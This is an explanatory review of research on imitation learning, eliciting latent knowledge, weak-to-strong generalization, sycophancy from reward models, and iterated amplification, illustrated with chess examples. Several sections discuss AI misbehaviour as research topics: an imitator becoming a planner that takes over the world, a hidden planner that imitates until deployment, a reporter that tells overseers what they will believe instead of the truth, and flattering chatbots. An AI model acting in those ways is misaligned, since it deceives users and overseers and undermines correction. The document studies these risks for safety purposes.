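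More complicated imitators can avoid this result, as can simple ones if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Action chunking, a popular technique, has a robot commit to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case in which errors can double at every step, which would multiply an error by about a million in 20 steps. Chunking reduces this growth, but so does having the robot decide at every step based on an earlier state, so the benefit doesn't come only from making fewer decisions.

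Chunking doesn't solve the whole problem. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes tests in which researchers disturbed robots that used it. They found many states in which errors grew, and few in which they could be confident that errors would die away. They conclude that developers who want a robot to recover from errors should train it to do so, because ordinary imitation learning won't reliably teach recovery.

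Recordings are also a poor way to learn a person's skill without their slips. If someone slips on 5 percent of steps, only 0.6 percent of their 100-step demonstrations are free of slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of recordings needed to match the slip-free demonstrator can grow exponentially with the length of the demonstrations, even if the learner knows exactly how the slips arise. If the learner can ask what the demonstrator would do in the situations it reaches, the number grows far more slowly, even though the answers also contain slips.

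### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger and similar methods assume that the imitator can start again after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that someone with only one car to crash can't train a driving program this way. Their imitator learns while it acts and is never reset. At each step it does the following:

1. It holds many candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that reflects how well the model has predicted the demonstrator so far.
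2. It makes a shortlist by dropping models whose weight is tiny compared with that of the better ones.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100 percent, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models are left on the shortlist for the chess position with the pawn on b5. One gives b6, bxa6 and the quiet move probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the other gives them 20, 50 and 30. The lower probabilities for the three moves are 20, 30 and 20 percent, which add up to 70, so the imitator chooses for itself 70 percent of the time and asks 30 percent of the time. If both models gave 50, 30 and 20, it would never ask, even though the person's move would still be uncertain, because it asks only when the models disagree.

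This rule gives a simple kind of safety. As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. Asking can raise the action's total probability to at most twice the demonstrator's. In the example, if the 50, 30 and 20 model is the true one, bxa6 is played 39 percent of the time instead of 30. An action that the demonstrator would never take in that situation has zero probability.

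Cohen and colleagues prove three main results about the imitator over its lifetime. First, the true model probably stays on the shortlist forever. If it started with a weight of one in a thousand and the shortlist cutoff is one in a million, the probability is at least 99.9 percent. Second, the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. Third, while the true model is on the shortlist, any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

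That last guarantee matters most for safety because it covers whole sequences of events, not just single actions. But the bound is very weak. Even with generous settings (two possible actions, a starting weight of one half on the true model and a cutoff of 0.05), the bound over 1,000 steps falls below 100 percent only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in 10^4,284. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but nobody could rely on it in practice.

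The method did much better in a simulation. An imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Most steps didn't call for a recommendation, and it asked on about 4 percent of those that did. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

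The simulated demonstrator was one of the half million candidates, and the theorems also require the demonstrator to be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many realistic settings. No existing chess model exactly describes any player. If every model on the shortlist shares the same mistake, their predictions will agree and the imitator won't ask the demonstrator.

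### Could an imitator become an optimiser?

Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that an imitator's errors could be dangerous as well as clumsy. People plan, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan too, but it won't plan exactly as they do. A person might plan only so far ahead, or limit how much they value any outcome, and the imitator might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered. He noted that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers could choose models that can't plan.

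Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as four claims:

1. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some of the human actions an imitator has seen will be that they achieve X as well as possible.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue X in the best way and not in the human way.
4. The best way to achieve X typically involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources for X.

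They reject the two claims in the middle. They argue that an imitator capable enough to take over the world should be capable enough to tell a human plan from an optimal one. Nobody has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world as a precaution, so even very careful human work looks nothing like that. An imitator also has to account for all of its training data, and a model in which people act like people in almost every situation, but like perfect planners in a few special ones, would be oddly complicated. Training will probably make any small change to a model that improves its predictions.

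In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, someone suggested that a second program could catch a scheming imitator by noticing that the person wouldn't act that way. Krueger replied that this would require an imitation nobody could distinguish from the person, which he didn't expect developers to have in time. When Cohen argued elsewhere that human data would quickly rule out dangerous planners, Krueger called it a very good argument. But he thought a neural network might learn in jumps, discovering how to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, and that it could be dangerous in between. If an imitator learns only from recordings, that period would normally come before anyone lets it act.

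A related worry is that training could produce a hidden planner with its own goal, which imitates people well until developers start to use it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would also need a part that actually predicts people. During training, the planner would only pass on that part's predictions, and "a rock could do that", so they expect training to put the planner's parameters to better use. This argument is about what training favours and can't rule out every exception. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the imitator that asks for help as a way to limit what such a planner could accomplish.

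### What chess says about the four claims

Chess partly supports the claim about simplicity. A program for perfect play can be much shorter than one for human play, but it would never finish choosing a move. Among programs that can choose one in reasonable time, the difference in length mostly disappears, because Leela's network is a long list of numbers like Maia's. For an imitator with limited computing time, optimal play may therefore be no simpler than human play.

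Some human actions look optimal in part of the data, because strong players usually play a move that clearly stands out. But human play can be distinguished from best play in the rest of the data, which is why Maia predicted people better than the engines did. An imitator that switched from human play to best play would therefore predict worse, and training would push it back toward human play.

Cohen and Hutter add that nobody could assemble a dataset containing only optimal actions, because people can't recognise them. Solved chess endgames are an exception, since tables of them would let someone keep only the human moves that preserve the best possible result. An imitator trained on those moves would have much less basis for predicting human mistakes. Developers get part of this effect when they keep only a person's successful attempts.

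In chess, imitators show little sign of becoming optimal players. Maia learned weaker players' mistakes along with their good moves. Adding search made Maia's predictions worse and improved Allie's predictions of strong players only slightly. Without search, Allie predicted strong players well but scored badly against them, because its errors made it weaker than the people it had learned from.

An imitator that always plays the most likely move is a partial exception, because it leaves out many individual mistakes and can play better than the people it copies. A more direct test would be to give Maia-3 a rating far above any human player's, such as 4000, and see how well it plays. Maia-3 can accept such a rating because it blends what it has learned for ratings of 0 and 5000. If it played much better than the best people, it would have learned something closer to playing well than to imitating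 people. If it played no better than a grandmaster, that would be evidence against Krueger's view, though only for a program that doesn't look ahead.

Chess also shows a gap in Cohen and Hutter's reply. The engines could plan well, but that didn't make them good at recognising human planning, which takes data about people. An imitator has such data, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion still seems right for situations like those in its training, though it is less secure in situations that no person has faced.

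Taking control of humanity is one of those situations, and no legal chess move is comparable. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever had total control, and that very few would allow human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly. A commenter on their paper objected that people have lacked the ability to take total control, but not necessarily the will. We have no record of what someone would do with that much power, just as no game record shows how a player rated 1500 would play if they could see twenty moves ahead. The commenter still thought imitators were probably safe, but mainly because they wouldn't become that powerful. Another commenter replied that few people want unlimited power and that people usually gain it slowly, so a good imitator would do the same.

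Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators should restrict systems that plan over the long term and can safely treat imitators differently. The restriction may be needed before imitators are ready. In a discussion with Cohen, another participant argued that a safe imitator has to copy people in detail, including biases and memories irrelevant to the task, while a system that pursues a goal needs to model only what helps it reach that goal. Cohen agreed that this makes imitation the harder problem in chess and, to a lesser extent, in driving. But he thought that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people reason about strategy. The other participant answered that it might need only a rough model of what people value, enough to know that they would resist.

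## Learning from human judgments: the truth or the judge

People can train an AI system by judging its answers instead of showing it what to do. The system could learn to give the right answer, or it could learn to predict what the judge will say. Both lead to the same answer when the judge is right, so questions that people can judge correctly don't show which one the system has learned. The difference matters on questions that people get wrong, which are the ones where we would most want help from a more capable system.

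So far, the difficulty of predicting people has mostly counted against imitation as a route to safe AI. It might be an advantage when a model learns from human judgments, because if the judge is harder to model than the truth, training may favour learning the truth.

### Is the diamond still in the vault?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some cases a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, so the video looks fine. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

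They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

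If the fake is good enough to fool everyone, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The training data can't include such a case, because nobody could label it correctly. And if people mislabel any of the training examples, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Making it expensive to simulate the judge

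Developers could penalise complexity, measured by the length of a description. The human simulator seems to need a whole model of how a person interprets evidence, while the direct translator only has to find a few concepts.

Christiano and colleagues reject any method if they can find a plausible case where it fails, and they found one here. The description of a person stays the same length however sophisticated the predictor becomes, but the description of the direct translator can keep getting longer. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for example, the translator needs a rule for recognising a diamond among them. With a large enough predictor, the description of the person could be shorter than that of the translator.

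Evidence from chess partly supports this worry. The smallest Maia-3 model has about 1/35,000 as many parameters as GPT-3.5 but predicts people's moves better, so a fairly good model of people can be tiny compared with a large AI system.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation. But if the predictor has ten trillion parts, even looking up an answer may take a lot of computation, and the person's reasoning may be easy to reproduce. Harder questions would help only if they were harder for the simulator than for the translator, and a question about an encrypted message could be too hard for both.

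Another idea is to reward reporters that answer before the predictor has finished working out the video. The direct translator can answer as soon as the theft appears in the calculations, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the person will see. This approach fails if a robber first rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human simulator can answer that the diamond is safe, because what people will believe is settled before the robber's decision to steal is.

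Developers could also use labels from someone who knows more than the judge. Suppose an operator secretly exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera and then labels the result. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would miss many of these tricks. A simulator of a viewer who checks for all hundred weaknesses would catch them, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. *Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. If someone who saw only a model's output could have written the training data, the model can most easily learn to simulate that person. The data therefore came from an external model that also saw the hidden instructions behind each output.

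*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its 2021 report, reviews 197 further proposals. Some would reward a reporter whose answers vary with events the camera doesn't show. But a human simulator could use the predictor's calculations as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, so its answers would vary without being more accurate.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating the judge is easier than translating. Nobody has shown that this is usually true, but we can't rely on the opposite.

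### A judge who is wrong one time in ten

Mistakes in the labels can matter more than any of these penalties. Suppose two judges each mark the answers to 100 subtraction problems as right or wrong, and each misjudges ten. One knows how to subtract but makes careless mistakes at random. The other has the smaller-from-larger bug described earlier, so she accepts 45 for 52 − 17 and rejects 35. If exactly ten problems need borrowing, and each answer she sees to those is either the correct one or the one her method gives, she misjudges those ten and no others.

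| | Careless judge | Judge with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new marks that a correct system would match | 90% | 90% |
| Share that the best predictor of the judge would match | 90% | 100% |
| Lowest possible average log loss | 0.33 nats | 0 |
| How often the best predictor's top guess is actually correct | 100% | 90% |

The careless judge marks 10 percent of problems wrong, and nothing about a problem shows whether it will be one of them. The best forecast of the judge's mark therefore always gives the correct mark a probability of 90 percent. A system that picks the most likely mark could learn from labels that are 90 percent right and be right every time.

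It could also memorise her ten slips, but listing them takes about 50 bits and would reduce log loss over the 100 examples by only about 47 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). The list would also be useless for the next problem.

One short rule predicts every mark made by the judge with the bug. If we initially thought this rule and random slips were equally likely, then after the 100 marks the rule would be about 130 trillion times as likely as random slips. Penalising complexity wouldn't help, because her method is simpler than correct subtraction.

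Real errors usually lie somewhere between these two kinds. A system that gives the judge's most likely answer will copy a mistake only if the judge is wrong more than half the time on some recognisable type of question. Suppose a judge misjudges 40 percent of the hardest quarter of questions and nothing else, an overall error rate of 10 percent. A system that knows the right answers and the judge's error rate on each type of question will still answer every question correctly. But if the judge misjudges 80 percent of one eighth of the questions, which is also 10 percent overall, the system will be wrong on that whole eighth, or 12.5 percent of questions, which is more than the judge gets wrong.

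*SIMIT* (2026) points out that errors unrelated to the question leave the best solution unchanged even when they are fairly common, but errors that coincide with a model's mistakes reinforce those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues thought that any systematic error could favour the human simulator. They thought developers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000 if an honest reporter needed 10,000 examples to learn. They suggested penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, having an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect what the reporter learns.

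In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a judge makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that always earns the best possible score simulates the judge. They also prove that training may produce such a simulator even when the judge makes no mistakes during training, if the judge would make mistakes in some other situation and the training method doesn't favor any system over others that score equally well.

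A penalty on complexity or computation is a preference of this kind, so the second theorem doesn't rule out that one could work. Also, both theorems are about systems that earn the best possible score, and real training usually falls well short of that.

### Small models as judges of large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what real training does by using a small language model in place of the human judge. The experiments, carried out at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, had three steps:

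1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The researchers then calculated how much the student had closed the gap between the supervisor and the best-trained large model. For example, if the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the best-trained model 80, the student has closed half the gap.

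Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every test. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent when their supervisors were nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.

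Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. In that task the right answer is a human preference, so the student had to learn about people from a model that predicted them badly. That may be one reason for the poor result, though the experiment didn't test it.

The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and students usually agreed more often than that. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because they had trained all the students to match the supervisor's labels, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

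Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. With unlimited data, they would expect a student to copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The students showed signs of such copying. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

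The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

### When the mistakes were easy to copy

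Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of errors in the labels while keeping their number the same. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but barely more accurate when they could reproduce the errors exactly. When the researchers added random errors to reproducible ones, the students ended up about as accurate as the labels had been without the random errors. The students had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, as in the subtraction example.

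In another version, the labels were wrong on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes.

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, so a student could imitate the supervisor by repeating it. Average recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. When confidence was rewarded, recovery was only 4.6 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the original questions.

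A serious limitation of the main results is that the students may have avoided their supervisors' mistakes because they had never learned much about how small models go wrong. But language models learn from text written by people, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at imitating human judges. Binz and colleagues' finding that newer base models predict people's choices better supports this expectation. Human judges may become easier to model, so developers can't count on the difficulty of modeling them to keep students from copying their mistakes.

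### Better ways to learn from a weak judge

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) helps explain why students can surpass their supervisors. A student that starts at 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by learning from a supervisor that is right only 70 percent of the time. The paper attributes this to the two having different knowledge. A student that makes the same mistakes as its supervisor has less to gain, even if both are accurate.

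The amount of training matters too. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student given 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly but was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 labels, it eventually became more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, based on both theory and experiments.

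Adding more labels doesn't remove a bias they share. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if both the student's earlier training and the new labels are biased, mixing the two won't generally lead to the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which labels to trust, and notes that confidently wrong labels can do great harm when a model faces unfamiliar kinds of examples.

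In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and found a method that recovered 97 percent.

Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent, models the errors of the judge, in this case the weak supervisor. For each example, it estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong from signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then combines the label with that prediction and trains on the corrected result. The method needs the strong model's prediction because the labels alone don't show which of them are wrong.

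When Wen and colleagues tried that method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers think the strong model's initial opinions were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because they hadn't asked for them in the best way. The agents could also have their predictions scored against the correct answers any number of times, an advantage that human supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

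### What raters like to hear

Developers commonly train chatbots by having raters compare two replies to the same message. The developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply a rater will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is designed to predict raters' judgments, it will learn to score agreement with the user highly if raters tend to prefer it.

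*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed rater comparisons collected by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training a chatbot to score well with the reward model sometimes made it less truthful and more agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

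Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something a chatbot does every time. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that agrees and 40 percent prefer one that corrects the mistake. A chatbot that copied this split would agree with mistaken users 60 percent of the time. A chatbot that always chose the reply with the higher predicted score would agree with them every time. If only 40 percent of raters preferred agreement, this second chatbot would always correct the user.

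*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how raters' comparisons produce a biased reward, which then trains a chatbot to agree with users more than it did before. It proposes a way to prevent this increase while keeping the chatbot as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced.

A bias towards agreement is especially easy for a reward model to learn because agreement is visible in the text, and the model can recognise it without knowing whether the user is right. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. This is right if the extra data comes from raters with the same bias, just as more marks from the judge with the subtraction bug would only add evidence for her rule. But raters with the time and knowledge to check the facts could provide different data.

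If developers know what a judge's bias is, they can also describe it to the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this with one-digit addition in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible an imagined evaluator was, and the model earned more reward for agreeing with wrong answers when the evaluator was more suggestible. After training, the researchers told the model for the first time that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all.

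The model wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent after ordinary training. With descriptions that didn't match the rewards, the figure was 47.6 percent, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. But the model learned to respond strongly to the description in only six of nine runs, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. The case was also unusually easy because the researchers had invented the evaluator's bias and could describe it exactly.

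## Ways to surpass people while starting from imitation

In the invented chess position with the pawn on b5, a perfect imitator wins 61.5 percent of its games, while a program that always plays bxa6 wins 80 percent. One way to close such a gap is to infer what people want and pursue it better than they do, but that requires an accurate account of their errors. Four other methods don't need as accurate a model of people. A system can imitate a person who has AI helpers, average out the mistakes of many people, or search for better actions while staying close to what people do. Developers can also use imitation only as a starting point and then reward the system for good results.

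### Imitating a person who has help

Christiano's scheme, *iterated amplification*, relies on the fact that people can do more when they delegate. Ajeya Cotra's summary of it, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant:

1. An AI system learns to do the job by imitating a person.
2. The person does the job again with many copies of that system. One copy finds a time for a meeting, another orders the client's lunch and another balances the client's budget.
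3. A new system learns to imitate what the person and the copies do together.
4. The person now works with copies of the new system, and the cycle repeats.

The copies are no more skilled than the person, but they are faster and many can run at once. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, except that a search program took the place of the person and helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term *imitative amplification* for the version in which each new system simply imitates the team.

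A commenter on Cotra's summary calculated how quickly the team grows if the person always has two copies and the first copies are useless. After *n* rounds, the system is in effect imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds and about a million after twenty.

Working with an AI system also makes some demonstrations easier to copy. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that a person could use one AI system for basic motions while producing training data for another. A person who stacked blocks using the robot's slow arm would take 10 seconds, as the robot does, so the robot could copy the demonstration.

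*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version of amplification on algorithmic problems. The system learned complex behaviour by combining solutions to easier subproblems, without any outside reward. The result is encouraging, but algorithmic problems are unusually easy to break into parts.

Human errors can add up in a large team. If an answer depends on all 1,023 members and each errs once in a thousand tasks, the team is right only 36 percent of the time. One remedy is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. If five copies are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. But if the system has learned to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, all five copies will write 45 for 52 − 17.

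### Does amplification need an exact copy?

Yudkowsky criticized the scheme at length in 2018 but found its central idea valuable. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and ordinary training can't offer that guarantee. Suppose developers train a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact copy of a person would add such a feature only if the person would.

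He thought exact copying was too demanding a goal, because a program that imitated the Go master Shusaku so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference would be harder to build than one that could beat him. By the time developers could copy a person exactly, they would already have a system powerful enough to be dangerous, and would need some other reason to trust it.

A rough copy might not be safe, depending on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise the same. He was much less comfortable with one that merely passes for human, because it could have any flaw that people can't detect.

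He also doubted that a team of trustworthy members would be trustworthy. If thousands of good people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what the computation does.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted imitators that never worked towards a harmful goal, even if they made plenty of mistakes, so that a worse copy would be less useful but no more dangerous. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, addresses the worry that 100 rounds of copying would lose many small details. It says that imitation mainly gets each new system started. Most of the safety is supposed to come from the person and the existing copies, who reward the new system for good behaviour and question it about its reasoning. They can do this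 because the new system is weaker than all of them together. But the plan needs systems that can explain any of their reasoning in terms people understand, which the FAQ calls a major open problem.

Christiano also hoped to reduce the amount of human behaviour a system has to copy. If the team can keep breaking questions into simpler ones, the person has to answer only very simple questions. Assuming amplification works at all, he saw a more than 50 percent chance of reducing the human part to small questions or eliminating it.

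Adding two 20-digit numbers shows the benefit of splitting a task into small steps. A model imitating a person on the whole task would face about 10⁴⁰ possible pairs of numbers and would have to learn the mistakes people make when adding long numbers. If a team of these models works column by column, each model only has to imitate a person adding two digits and a carried 0 or 1. There are only 200 such questions, so developers could check every answer.

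Somebody still has to supply the method for splitting up the problem, and there is no obvious way to do that for designing a city. Yudkowsky doubted that general intelligence divides up this way, because much human thinking doesn't happen in steps that people can put into words. For example, someone who can discuss Go but can't develop an intuition from playing it is missing something important.

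Another participant pointed out that the original difficulty returns in later rounds, when each new system has to imitate an entire team. Christiano planned for the team to inspect the new system during training. He therefore had a good answer to the claim that amplification needs an exact copy of a person, but it makes safety depend mostly on inspection.

### Letting the players vote

An imitator can also surpass people by avoiding mistakes that only a few of them make. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform everyone it learned from.

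A model that draws its moves with the same probabilities as a group of players can't outperform the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But it may do so if it favours its most likely moves. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, which is the one the players would choose by vote.

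Suppose each player chooses between two moves and is right 70 percent of the time. Voting helps enormously if the players err independently. But suppose instead that everyone is right in 60 percent of positions, while in the other 40 percent only a quarter of players avoid the same tempting mistake. Each player is still right 70 percent of the time, but voting now makes the results worse:

| How the players err | One player | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
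|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78% | more than 99.9% |
| By falling for the same traps | 70% | 66% | 60% |

The same thing happens in the position with the pawn on b5. The most popular move is b6, so a model that always plays the most likely move wins 55 percent of its games there, less than the players' 61.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each called ChessFormer, on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included only the written moves and results, not the players' ratings or a picture of the board. At a temperature close to 0, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

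The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature of the network trained to imitate the weakest players from 1 to nearly 0 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players make different blunders.

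Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed to surpass its players because their moves were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

But all three networks reached about the same level, so 1500 may have been the limit for this network design. Each network had to track the board from the written moves alone, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

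Maia provides separate evidence that voting helps weaker players more. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the versions trained on the weakest players seem to beat those players at low temperature. The version trained on players rated in the 1900s seems weaker than the people it imitates, except in the very fastest games. Strong players' remaining advantage may come from looking ahead, which Maia doesn't do.

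For this route, a model of people must rank the best move first, but its probabilities can otherwise be badly wrong. The route works only if somebody already plays the good moves. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

### When people share a misconception

A model that imitates people's writing can give the right answer even when most people are wrong, if the people who know more also write more. Suppose 1 percent of people are lawyers who know the answer to a legal question, and everyone else shares the same misconception. If each lawyer writes 200 times as much about the question as each non-lawyer, roughly two thirds of the text comes from lawyers, and the model's most likely answer is the right one.

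*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this *skill selection*, and distinguishes it from *denoising*, in which independent errors cancel out. It also describes *skill generalization*, in which a model combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, a model might combine a cryptographer's knowledge with a lawyer's to work out whether exporting an algorithm is legal.

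They tested these ideas with made-up facts about fictional people and places. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew at most 10 percent of the facts. A model could still become highly accurate if enough experts wrote mainly about what they knew.

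In practice, errors are often shared, including among AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 language models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the best model, since nobody knows which model is best until they have the correct answers.

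*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of their errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that, in its model of committee voting, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes when errors are positively correlated.

### Searching near a human model

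To correct a mistake that most people make, a system needs some evidence besides their choices. In chess, it can look ahead and estimate how likely each move is to win. It can then balance the expected result against closeness to a model of human play, by maximising

expected reward − λ × KL(new policy‖human model)

where λ (lambda) sets how much it costs to depart from the human model. For a single decision, the best solution is to make the probability of each action proportional to

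human probability × exp(expected reward / λ)

If the human model gave every action the same probability, this would be the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1/λ. Here is what the formula gives in the invented position, where b6 wins 55 percent of games, bxa6 wins 80 percent and the third move wins 50 percent:

| λ | b6 / bxa6 / third move | Games won | KL divergence from the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
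| Very large | 50 / 30 / 20 | 61.5% | 0 nats |
| 0.5 | 43 / 42 / 15 | 64.7% | 0.03 nats |
| 0.1 | 12 / 85 / 3 | 76.2% | 0.67 nats |
| Close to 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 80.0% | 1.20 nats |

With a moderate λ, the system usually plays the best move even though most people don't. If the human model gives an action zero probability, the system never plays it, whatever the value of λ.

Jacob and colleagues used this idea in chess and Go. A common way of looking ahead explores moves partly according to how likely a network thinks they are, which approximately solves a similar problem with the KL divergence taken in the other order. They used Maia for chess and trained their own network on professional games for Go. In each case the program looked at only 50 continuations before choosing a move. These are the shares of human moves that it predicted correctly:

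| Human model and players | No search | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia for the 1100s | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia for the 1500s | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia for the 1900s | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia much worse at predicting people. Judging by the table, they seem to have given the human model too little weight. When it had more weight, search improved the predictions, especially for stronger players, as it did with Allie.

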